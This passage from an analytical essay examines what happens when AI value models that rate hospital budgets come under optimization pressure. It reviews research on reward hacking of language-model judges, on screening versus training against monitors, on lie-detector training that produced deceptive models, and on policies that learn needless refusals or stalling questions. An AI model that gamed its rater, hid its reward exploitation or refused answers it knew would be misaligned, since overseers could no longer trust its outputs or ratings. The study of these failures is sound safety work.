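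They also found signs that models adapt to the Arena itself. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Unlike the lucky copy's 17 points, this gain would remain in a fresh batch of Arena votes, because the model had become better at what Arena users ask for.

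### A value model's errors don't average out

A test set's error in measuring a model's accuracy is mostly sampling noise. Another 4,000 labels from the same source would produce a different error, so fresh data exposes the majority-vote attack immediately. But a value model that overrates long contingency plans will overrate them in both this year's budget and next year's, so using it to rate a fresh batch of budgets doesn't reveal the mistake.

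The Ladder keeps a reported score close to the score a submission would earn on unlimited fresh questions marked in the same way. For a value model, it would keep the reported rating close to the model's own average rating, which may be far from idealized approval.

Some of a value model's errors may be noise. Suppose the model rates a hospital budget by averaging the verdicts of 100 simulated reviewers drawn at random. If the hospital uses the same 100 reviewers every time, staff can end up tailoring budgets to those particular reviewers, and the theory of reused test sets applies directly. A new draw of reviewers would expose this problem, but not a mistake that all the simulated reviewers share. To catch a shared mistake, the hospital needs another source of judgment, such as people who know how earlier budgets turned out. Retraining the value model on new human judgments would also help,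 unless the people providing them make the same mistake.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives examples of systematic error from several months of running AI systems that review contracts and software. A language-model judge praised one program's conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness. A human expert gave it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory and crash. Another program discarded all error messages, and the judge praised this as defensive error handling. Wahi argues that such leniency is worse than noise because it always errs in the same direction, so an optimizer can exploit it.

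A systematic error is also easier to exploit than noise. The majority-vote attacker needs 1,000 submissions to gain 11 points on one leaderboard, and the gain doesn't carry over to any other. A finance office needs only two drafts, identical except for the contingency plan, to discover that longer plans get higher ratings, and it can use that trick every year. The good record of reused benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that repeated queries to a value model are safe. But a board that notices a simple, stable error can allow for it, and allowing for the random quirks of 4,000 labels is much harder.

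### Revising a draft until the rating rises

In the experiments closest to the finance office's routine, a language model revises a piece of work in response to ratings. Nobody retrains the model, so any optimization happens in the drafts.

An early example is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 edited college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version and suggested changes. Human annotators later scored the same essays by the same criteria. The model's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human scores for its later essays rose too.

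Much of the inflation seems to have come from the history that the editor and the judge shared. When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essays one at a time, without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the judge's fixed opinions do not explain the inflation. The gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. A hospital could avoid this shared history by starting a new session for each rating.

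A draft can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into code and then revised each result seven times, using a judge's scores and comments. The correct tables were known, so Kim could measure accuracy exactly. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from other documents.

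Kim then repeated the process without the judge's comments, telling the model only to improve its previous answer. On the 99 tables that went through both versions, accuracy fell by the same amount. The instruction to change something was enough to make the model damage good tables, even without a faulty judge. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes a similar decline in GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy fell as it repeatedly revised its own answers but rose when it took a majority vote among independent attempts. Falling accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a loop has exploited its rater.

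Kim also tried a rule much like the Ladder, which accepts a revision only if its score beats the current one by a set margin. No margin improved on the first answer for both sets of tables. For the financial tables, the only margins that avoided harm were so strict that they accepted no revisions. The revisions did include better versions. A margin can filter out small fluctuations in the scores, but it couldn't supply the information needed to find those versions, because the judge often gave different versions the same score and its rankings changed when it scored them again.

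Wahi's report contains a clearer case of exploitation. One AI system repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another, which reviewed contract clauses, and a judge assessed the reviewer's explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no better at finding defects. The rewritten instructions had made it begin every explanation with standard phrases full of keywords that the judge rewarded. This is a field report by one author, based on small sets of cases and single runs, but the mechanism is plain. The trick would probably have worked on new contracts too, since the judge would have rewarded the same keywords there.

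Wahi's main evidence of a real gain has a related weakness, because a language-model judge scored all the contracts. After one round of optimization on 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 that guided the changes and by 10.5 points, or two contracts, on the 19 held back. This suggests that the improvement carries over to new contracts, but it can't show that a human reviewer would see an improvement.

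People didn't do the revising in any of these experiments. Finance staff have information about the hospital that the value model lacks, and they can refuse a change that would raise the rating for no good reason. If the model's feedback is that the contingency plan is too short, an officer might work out what the hospital would need in a bad winter and lengthen the plan to cover it. That is advisory use, even after ten rounds. Another officer might lengthen the plan because the last page added a point, and keep adding pages until the rating stops rising. That officer is searching for a high rating, and if the board believes it is still only taking advice, its advisory use has collapsed into optimization.

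## Is screening with a value model different in kind from training on it?

In screening, the hospital uses the ratings only to decide which drafts to reject. It rejects every draft rated below a threshold it has set, and does not tell the candidate generator (whoever or whatever writes the drafts) why a draft failed.

Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that screening with a test is very different from training on it, not just a gentler version of the same thing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later essay on which tests developers should train on, recounts his argument, which was about screening whole AI systems for misalignment. The same reasoning applies to screening budgets with a value model.

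Suppose 10% of a generator's drafts are good, and the test passes 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 90 of the 100 good ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 bad ones. A hospital that draws drafts until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting a good one. If a software supplier instead trains the generator until its drafts pass, MacDermott expects the chance of a good draft would probably stay near 10%. He assumes the test is easy to get round, because any bad draft that fails is very similar to a bad one that passes.

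He illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Both test people by asking for a translation of "I want a million pounds". Alice stops strangers on a street corner, and the first one who can translate the sentence does speak French. Bob puts up a poster with the prize, the sentence and a note that he is waiting at the next corner. The first person to read it looks up the translation with ChatGPT and collects the money. Bob is no more likely to have found a French speaker than if he had picked a passer-by at random. The answer is equally easy to fake in both cases, but Alice's strangers had no chance to prepare.

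### Where the two figures come from

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a passing draft is good:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good drafts ÷ pass rate of bad drafts)

The fraction in brackets is the test's *likelihood ratio*, here 90 ÷ 10 = 9. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds afterwards are 1 to 1. The rule applies only if the hospital draws its drafts independently from an unchanging generator. Nobody is trying to get round the test, so it doesn't matter how easy that would be.

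Screening also limits optimization pressure in a way that picking the top-rated draft does not. In this example 18% of drafts pass, so screening makes each passing draft 1/0.18, or about 5.6, times as likely as before, a KL divergence of 1.7 nats. The budget without a billing office turns up once in 10,000 drafts and gets the highest rating. A hospital that takes the first passing draft will adopt that budget about once in 1,800 attempts, however many drafts it rejects. If the hospital instead picked the top-rated draft out of a million, it would adopt that budget almost every time. The protection disappears if the hospital raises the threshold until only one draft in 10,000 passes, since every passing draft will then have the flaw, or if it collects many passing drafts and picks the one with the highest rating.

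The 10% is a judgement about how training behaves. Training adjusts a model in small steps towards whatever earns more reward. If a small change would make a bad draft pass without making it good, while a good draft would take a large change, training will probably reach the small change first. MacDermott acknowledges that this isn't quite a mathematical question, since nobody can be sure how the added reward alters the path of training.

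In one limit, ideal training would even give the same result as screening. Screening gives failing answers probability zero and keeps the relative probabilities of passing ones. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distribution and notes that, of all the generators whose answers always pass, it is the closest to the original in KL divergence. The paper then compares it with the target of a common training method, which rewards a model for passing and subtracts a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible result of that training multiplies the probability of every passing answer, relative to the failing ones, by e^(1/β), so it approaches the screened distribution as β shrinks towards zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes such training as an approximate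 Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior.

With the hospital's numbers and β = 1, ideal training would produce drafts that pass 37% of the time and are good 19% of the time. With β = 0.2, 97% would pass and 49% would be good. In both cases, exactly half of the passing drafts are good, just as with screening. MacDermott's pessimistic figure therefore depends on real training deviating from this ideal.

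Kruszewski and colleagues give a reason to expect that it will. The training method heavily penalizes answers outside the target distribution but only lightly penalizes leaving out large parts of it, so the model tends to concentrate on a small subset of passing answers. Their experiments used mathematical proofs, which a computer can check reliably, so their concern was a loss of variety. With a fallible value model, the subset might consist mostly of good budgets or mostly of overrated ones. If β is zero, the training objective scores a generator that writes only good passing drafts the same as one that writes only bad passing drafts.

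In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training on a lie detector's verdicts produced honest models in some conditions and models that deceived more than 85% of the time in others.

### When training on the test can win

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the arithmetic of screening but objects to the conclusion that a developer should always keep a good test out of training. Bayes' rule also applies to a trained generator, and training can change both of its inputs. Training probably lowers the likelihood ratio, because the generator learns to produce bad drafts that pass, but it may also raise the base rate, the share of drafts that are good before testing. The odds that a passing draft is good depend on the product of the two.

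Suppose the supplier trains the generator on the value model's ratings, and the hospital then screens the new drafts with the same model. The figures below are invented and show one case each way.

| | Good before the test | Good drafts that pass | Bad drafts that pass | Good among passing drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training loses | 20% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
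| Training wins | 40% | 90% | 45% | 57% |

In the losing case, training multiplies the odds of a good draft by 2.25 but divides the test's likelihood ratio by 6. In the winning case, it multiplies the odds by 6 and divides the ratio by 4.5. The test becomes much weaker in both cases, so someone who looked only at the test would conclude that training did harm each time.

The reply suggests how training might raise the base rate so much. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a stronger one would fake easily. If developers train on the test early, they may push the model towards really being good, and it may stay that way as it becomes more capable. The test could then be nearly useless by the end of training and still have been worth training on. This is a conjecture about how values form in AI systems, and the reply gives no measurements for it. For a budget-writing model, the equivalent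 would be learning to cost each ward properly before learning which phrases the value model overrates.

Training can also make a test worse than no test. Suppose the value model gives lower scores to drafts that mention uncertain costs. Careful drafts mention them, but the drafting model learns in training to leave them out of bad drafts. If 60% of good drafts and 90% of bad ones then pass, screening lowers the share of good drafts the hospital has to choose from, from 10% to 7%.

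Screening whole AI systems also costs far more than screening drafts. With MacDermott's numbers, a hospital needs between five and six drafts on average to get one that passes, which costs very little if software writes them. The reply's example is a developer whose training runs cost $10 billion each and who can afford to discard only a few. Such a developer may have to accept a system that fails the test, and would then care more about the base rate than about how much a pass reveals. A supplier that wants a better budget-writing model faces a milder version of this problem, since discarding a trained model costs far more than discarding a draft.

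### Weak tests and similar candidates

MacDermott concedes that screening achieves little if good candidates are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of candidates are good, and good ones pass only twice as often as bad ones, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Screening still differs from training in this case, but it raises the chance of getting a good candidate by only about one percentage point.

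Several weak tests could make up for this if their errors were independent, but language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes. Seven independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 128, which would raise a probability of 1% to 56%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training, reports that nine leading judges together carry about as much information as two independent votes. Two independent tests, each with a ratio of 2, would raise 1% to only 4%.

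A test's likelihood ratio also depends on the generator whose outputs it screens. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. As the generators got stronger, the judges rejected far fewer of their wrong solutions and accepted only slightly more of their right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones.

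A hospital could therefore lose much of the benefit of screening without anyone training on its value model. Suppose that good drafts always pass 90% of the time. On the weaker generator's drafts, a checker like that one has a likelihood ratio of 2.8, so screening raises the share of good drafts from 10% to 24%. On the stronger generator's drafts, the ratio is 1.1. Even if 22% of those drafts are good, screening raises the share only to 23%, about what the hospital got by screening the weaker generator. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in one comparison, where screening by the same judge closed about three-quarters of the gap between a smaller and a larger model. Stronger generators are still worth having, but an old measurement of the value model's accuracy doesn't apply to their drafts.

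The candidates may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. One response to MacDermott was that ideas for building safe AI probably succeed or fail together, because the same community came up with them and they face the same underlying difficulty. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the candidates are good and a 90% chance that all are bad. If the first candidate tested passes, it has a 50% chance of being good. But each failure is evidence that the whole batch is bad, so the chance falls to 10% if the second candidate is the first to pass, and to about 1% if the third is. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will get a good candidate 10% of the time, the same as without a test.

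Most real cases lie in between. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the candidates are good and that none are. The base rate is still 10%, but trying candidates until one passes yields a good one only 35% of the time. Budgets from one piece of software may all be bad together in this way, for example if they rely on the same wrong forecast of patient numbers. If a hospital has rejected a dozen of the software's drafts, it should trust a thirteenth that passes less than it would trust a first draft that passes, unless it already knows how often the software produces good budgets.

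### When the generator learns from the verdicts

MacDermott's argument assumes that no information about a verdict reaches whatever produces the next candidate. Alice meets this condition only as long as the strangers she questions don't talk to each other. If the people she turns away tell their friends what she asked, the next few passers-by will have the translation ready, and she will be in the same position as Bob even though she never put up a poster.

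Finance staff could break the condition just as easily. Suppose they sometimes patch a failed draft with a cosmetic change that gets it through, and otherwise discard it and start again. If they never patch, the budget that finally passes is good 50% of the time. That falls to 35% if they patch one failed draft in ten, 24% at one in four, 16% at one in two, and 10% if they patch every one. This happens without anyone training a model, and the percentage falls fastest when patching is still rare.

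These figures assume that a patch never improves a draft, and MacDermott makes the corresponding assumption about training. But staff might respond to a rejection by finding and fixing the fault. If they revised every failed draft, about half of the revisions to bad drafts would have to succeed for the final budget to be as reliable as under pure screening. With a higher success rate, revising would be more reliable than starting again. The disagreement between MacDermott and the reply is also about how often a response to a failed test repairs the fault rather than just hiding it.

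MacDermott recognizes that developers rarely follow his condition strictly. In ordinary machine learning, they use scores on held-out validation data to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just one above a threshold. He still thinks much of this work amounts to trying things at random until something scores well, and that overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. Reusing ordinary benchmarks has only mild effects, which supports his claim about overfitting, but this is weaker evidence about a value model, whose errors are largely systematic.

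How much optimization pressure a test comes under depends largely on what designers do when a candidate model fails it. They can add the test to the training reward, which gives the model feedback at every step. They can leave it out of the reward but keep adjusting their methods until the score improves, which gives much weaker feedback through a few human decisions. Or they can investigate the failure and change the method only once they understand what went wrong. Each option applies less pressure than the one before, but even the last applies more than discarding the candidate and drawing another at random.

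Strict screening is hard to maintain, though, because it wastes information. The reply to MacDermott recommends using failures to learn which methods are bad and dropping them, and argues that this beats drawing at random from the same list. That is sensible if the test is good, but the verdicts then influence which methods are used next, and the 50% figure no longer follows from Bayes' rule alone. It also becomes harder for the designers to judge their progress. A rising pass rate could mean that the drafts are better, or that the surviving methods are the ones whose faults the value model doesn't detect. To tell these apart, the designers need another measure that has not guided their choices.

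*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors using some tests in training and reserving others for evaluation. After training on a test, the bad behavior that remains is mostly behavior the test misses, so passing it again is weak evidence of good behavior. The essay treats being held out as a matter of degree. A reserved test is less held out the more it fails in the same cases as the tests used in training, and it can degrade when developers train on a related test. Even a hospital that never shares its value model's ratings would therefore need to know what its supplier trained the budget-writing software on.

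## What does a policy learn when it is trained on the advisor's ratings?

A hospital board can treat a value model's ratings as advice while its software supplier uses the same ratings to train the program that writes the budgets. Researchers call a model in training a *policy*. Training changes what the policy tends to propose, so it affects every later budget, including those that nobody rates, whereas revising a draft to raise its rating affects only that draft.

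### How ratings reach training

The most direct way to train a policy on the advisor's ratings is to use them as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a question, a judge rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small language models this way on open-ended medical and scientific questions. A second language model decided which criteria on a list each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

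They found that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. When GPT-OSS-20B scored each item from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false, its verdicts became less accurate in all four settings, yet the resulting policies did better in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because the policy learns only from differences in score between answers to the same question, and finer scores produce fewer ties. Some of the gains were small, and a stronger language model did the final scoring. So a hospital that has found its value model accurate enough to consult hasn't yet tested how well it works as a training reward.

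Ratings can also be used to filter training examples. The policy then learns to imitate the examples that passed, without being given their scores. The AI company Anthropic describes a similar method, in which its Claude models use a written constitution for Claude's behavior to generate responses that fit the constitution's values and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on these responses and rankings.

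Repeated filtering can make a rare kind of draft common, even though each round only throws out the worse drafts. Suppose the supplier keeps the top-rated half of a large batch, trains the policy to write drafts like those, and repeats the process with the new policy. If the policy imitates perfectly, each round doubles the share of any rare kind of draft that always gets a top rating. Budgets without a billing office, which start at one in 10,000 drafts, would make up about 10% of drafts after ten rounds and all of them after 14.

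A third route is to train on logs of which recommendations people accepted. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns billions of tokens of interactions between programmers and its model into reward signals and produces a new version of the model every five hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simpler version of the same loop, in which the reward is a record of whether the programmer accepted each suggestion. The system records an acceptance if the programmer presses the Tab key, and a rejection if the programmer does something else or ten seconds pass.

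According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, Cursor's training made the model's edits last longer and reduced dissatisfied replies by about 3%. But the model also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Users' acceptance is also a proxy that a policy can exploit.

Cursor trains on its logs deliberately, and its users judge the suggestions themselves. A hospital's logs, however, could carry a value model's ratings into training unintentionally. If boards adopt the top-rated of three drafts 80% of the time, top-rated drafts make up a third of all drafts but 80% of the adopted ones. Software trained on adopted budgets would therefore learn from the ratings even if the supplier deleted every score from the files. The supplier might also train a second model to predict which drafts boards will accept, which Cursor describes as a simple way to get more suggestions accepted.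 That model would learn many of the value model's preferences. This two-step version is an extrapolation from the coding tools.

Ratings could also reach training by accident, for example if a supplier left a column of them in a file that its training software reads. This would matter because a training signal can have side effects that are hard to see. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning and made the model more likely to exploit its reward without mentioning it.

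A supplier that uses the ratings as a reward or a filter has decided to train on them, though the board may not know. When ratings enter the training data through logs or by accident, it may be that nobody decided to train on them, and that would be the clearest case of advisory use turning into optimization.

### Which flaw does the policy find first?

A value model will have many flaws, and a supplier can look for them by showing it bad drafts and recording which ones it rates highly. This doesn't reveal which flaws a policy will come to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple answer. Training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates *exposure*:

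exposure = how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose the policy writes 256 drafts in each training step. One draft in 10,000 has no billing office, and the value model always accepts it. One in 50 has a contingency plan padded with empty pages, and the model accepts half of those. Padding is the less serious flaw and is less likely to be accepted when it occurs, but its exposure is 100 times as high. It earns about 2.6 rewards per step, while the missing billing office earns one about every 39 steps. If Lyu and colleagues are right, the policy will learn to pad the plan before it learns to leave out the billing office.

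The researchers tested this with a small language model of 1.5 billion parameters as the policy, which they trained to solve math problems. A judge, also a language model, compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept. The policy produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers.

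Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the flaws themselves. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these rates across three starting policies, so the same flaw could be common in one policy and rare in another while the judge accepted it equally often in both.

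The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs paired each of four judges with each of the three starting policies, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. Nine used the other three judges on hard problems only, and three were controls without planted flaws. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited when, in two tests in a row, the share of test answers that used the flaw, were wrong and were still accepted had risen by at least five percentage points.

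The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. In five runs, it was neither.

The policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards from each exploited flaw before its behavior clearly changed. Since the number needed was roughly constant, the policy learned to exploit a flaw with twice the exposure in about half the time. In the main runs, it did not learn to exploit any flaw that started with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step.

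Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times, nothing happened. Lyu and colleagues explain this by how their training method, GRPO, turns rewards into changes in the policy. It subtracts the average reward for a group of eight answers to the same problem and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer gets a push of

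√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

An answer gets a push of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. Honest attempts usually fail on hard problems, so a flawed answer that the judge accepts there has few other accepted answers beside it and gets a larger push. In the experiment, the push was about 2.6 times what the same answer would have received on an easy problem. A policy that writes budgets might therefore be most likely to exploit its judge on the requests it finds hardest, such as a budget for a hospital that cannot cover its costs, which are also the requests on which a board most needs good advice.

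In the three control runs, which used the most vulnerable judge and the hard problems, no flaw became common within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which planted flaw a policy exploits first, but not that a policy would have found one on its own. Other models might produce such flaws more often, or find flaws that nobody was tracking.

Ordinary training data might provide that help. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which one the policy exploited first. They also cite the Countdown-Code experiment, in which cheating solutions made up about 1% of the training examples and the cheating came back during later reinforcement learning.

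A supplier that filters examples by their ratings and then uses the ratings as a reward could plant flaws itself, because the filter keeps the flawed drafts that the value model accepts. One round of filtering would not have made flaws common enough to spread here. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, so a filter that kept every flawed answer would have made flawed answers about five times as common, raising their combined share from 0.01% to about 0.05%. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, no flaw spread even when it made up 0.3% of the examples. Several rounds of filtering could raise the share to a dangerous level.

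The supplier may not be able to prevent exploitation by fixing each flaw as it comes up. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a fixed rule blocking the first exploited flaw, the policy exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. A more accurate judge may not help either. Of two closely related judges, one correctly judged about 98% of the policy's ordinary answers and the other about 93%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted more of the planted flaws.

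### Errors about one answer and errors about a whole category

A vulnerable judge could miss the flaws in that experiment on many problems. A value model can also be wrong about a single budget, or about budgets of one kind. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of these errors a policy carries over to questions it was not trained on.

Yue and Vance trained two language models, Qwen with 7 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion, in 814 runs. The policy could answer a short factual question or reply that it didn't know. It earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one the judge rejected, and half a point for saying it didn't know. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. Some judges were language models that saw only the question and the answer. Others had the correct answers, and a third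 group had errors that Yue and Vance had placed by hand.

When a judge's errors concerned single answers, the policy memorized them one question at a time, and they barely spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its ratings 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows that the policy had learned that judge's particular mistakes. On new questions the difference was 3 points, or about 9% of the original effect. One of the artificial judges accepted an arbitrary 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, it accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions. For new questions, it accepted 35% to 36%, the rate chance would produce.

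A judge's knowledge transferred just as poorly. Even when the judge had the correct answers, training on its ratings corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. This suggests that if a hospital trains a policy on a wise value model's ratings, the policy may learn little of that model's wisdom about particular budgets.

A judge's doubts about a whole category did spread to questions outside the training set. The clearest case is the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the 270 capitals on Yue and Vance's test list. Its training questions included 17 other capitals of former states. It answered 12 correctly, and one strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training with that judge, Llama said it didn't know the answer for 98% of the 187 capitals, though none of them had appeared in training. It still answered nearly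 every question about the capitals of present-day states.

The judge gave a probability of 0.96 that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers above 0.98, so this slight doubt led it to reject the answer nearly every time. They made the judges strict because, at the normal setting, this one accepted so many wrong answers that policies never learned to say they didn't know.

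To test whether these few rejections were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former states. They first used a lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key would. When the list accepted all 12 answers, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known. When the list rejected all 12, Llama refused 90%. In both cases Llama refused only 6% to 8% of the ordinary test questions, so the loss didn't show up in its overall refusal rate.

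They also tried intermediate numbers with a stricter list, copied from another judge:

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known capitals Llama refuses | Known capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The rest of the list is strict, which accounts for some of the loss in the first row. Even so, four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama drop most of the category.

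Llama also became more extreme than its judges. One strict judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with that judge, Llama refused to give 89% of those former-state answers and only 5% of the present-day ones. Across four strict judges, Llama refused to give between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The policy has no access to the judge on a new question, so its refusals have to depend on what it can recognize itself. It can recognize the kind of question, but not which particular answers the judge would have accepted.

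This exaggeration can also work in the other direction, making a policy refuse less often than its judge would reject answers. At a more lenient setting, the same judge would have rejected 44% of Llama's answers about former states, but the policy trained on its ratings refused only 7% of the time. Two other judges at that setting would have rejected 30% and 41%, and the policies trained on their ratings refused 42% and 38% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. Training may therefore remove a doubt that affects a minority of cases, but it doesn't do so reliably.

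Taking the majority vote of five judges did not help when Yue and Vance made the panel as strict as a single judge. The panel rejected 11 of Qwen's 12 correct training answers and 10 of Llama's. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%. The judges often wrongly rejected the same answers. In one comparison of four judges, at least two of the other three agreed with between 76% and 88% of a judge's wrongful rejections. A looser panel would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with one. Training with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no loss of capitals.

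The policies could still produce the correct capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the reply "I don't know", the Llama policies trained with the first strict judge gave the right capital for 94% of the questions they had refused to answer.

Errors about the form of an answer also spread. When a judge rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This fits Lyu and colleagues' results, since a policy can give the same stock answer to any problem. A hospital whose value model overrates long contingency plans could have the same problem, because a policy can easily learn to lengthen the plan in any budget.

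### A mild bias about one kind of moral case

Both studies used small models on factual or mathematical tasks, so applying their results to a value model is an inference. Suppose a value model slightly underrates budgets that spend more on patients who will not recover. It rates the good ones two points lower on average than other good budgets, though idealized approval would rate them equally. This does little harm while the board only consults the model, because two points will rarely settle an argument and the head of nursing can object.

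Suppose the supplier trains its software to write budgets that pass a threshold. Good budgets of this kind average 82 points, and good budgets of other kinds average 84. Within each group, the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | Good budgets for dying patients rejected | Other good budgets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16% | 2% |
| 83 | 69% | 31% |

The bias is the same in both rows, but raising the threshold by three points makes rejection the usual result instead of an occasional one. In Yue and Vance's experiments, when a judge rejected half of the correct answers of one kind, refusals on new questions of that kind rose by 10 percentage points. When it rejected 80%, they rose by 39 points. So a threshold of 80 would probably have little effect on what the software proposes, while a threshold of 83 might train it to stop proposing much of this spending.

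Dropping the threshold and using the ratings as the reward may not solve the problem. Suppose eight drafts in a group differ only in whether they include the extra spending, and four get 84 points while the other four get 82. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the ratings, so the higher-rated drafts receive a push of +0.94 and the others −0.94. A 20-point gap would produce the same pushes. In practice, drafts also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect. If those differences added their own standard deviation of two points, the push from the bias would fall by about half. But it would point in the same direction every time, while the effects of unrelated differences would tend to cancel out over many groups.

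In Yue and Vance's experiments, the policy could avoid a rejection by saying it didn't know. Budget-writing software could avoid a rejection by leaving funding for the care of dying patients at last year's level. The board could still choose among the drafts, but all of them might treat these patients the same way. Its members might not notice, since the average rating would have gone up. They could switch off the value model and still get the same kind of draft, because the bias would now be in the budget-writing software. If the result about blocked refusals carries over, they could still get a competent budget for this care by asking for one directly, but they would have to know that it was missing.

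Moral cases may not behave like capitals. A policy can easily recognize a question about a former state, but a budget raises many moral issues at once, and the policy may not pick out the one that lowers the rating. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests. Judges scored two models' responses to 1,200 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones in ten categories, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so there was no pattern to test by training. If a value model's errors are scattered like this, a policy is more likely to become cautious in general. On one set of questions, the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of the correct answers, spread over all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen policies ended up answering every question by saying they didn't know.

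Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training. For factual questions, a developer can do this without an answer key by using the answers the untrained model gives consistently. This doesn't work for a value model, because a policy can consistently propose a bad budget. People would have to review a sample of rejected drafts and say which ones deserved to pass. A year of advisory use would give them a useful sample. The same records would show how often each known flaw appears in the drafts and how often the value model accepts it, which is all a supplier needs to estimate exposure.

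## Do people who consult ratings defer to them, and does deference amount to optimization?

A hospital can keep its value model's ratings out of all training and forbid its staff to revise drafts for a higher score. Its board may still stop debating and vote for whichever budget the model rates highest, in which case the ratings would determine the result.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes *automation bias* as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of *commission* when they follow bad advice, as the board would if it adopted a top-rated budget despite the head of nursing's well-founded objection. They make errors of *omission* when they miss a problem, such as a missing billing office, because the automated aid did not flag it. The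 opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

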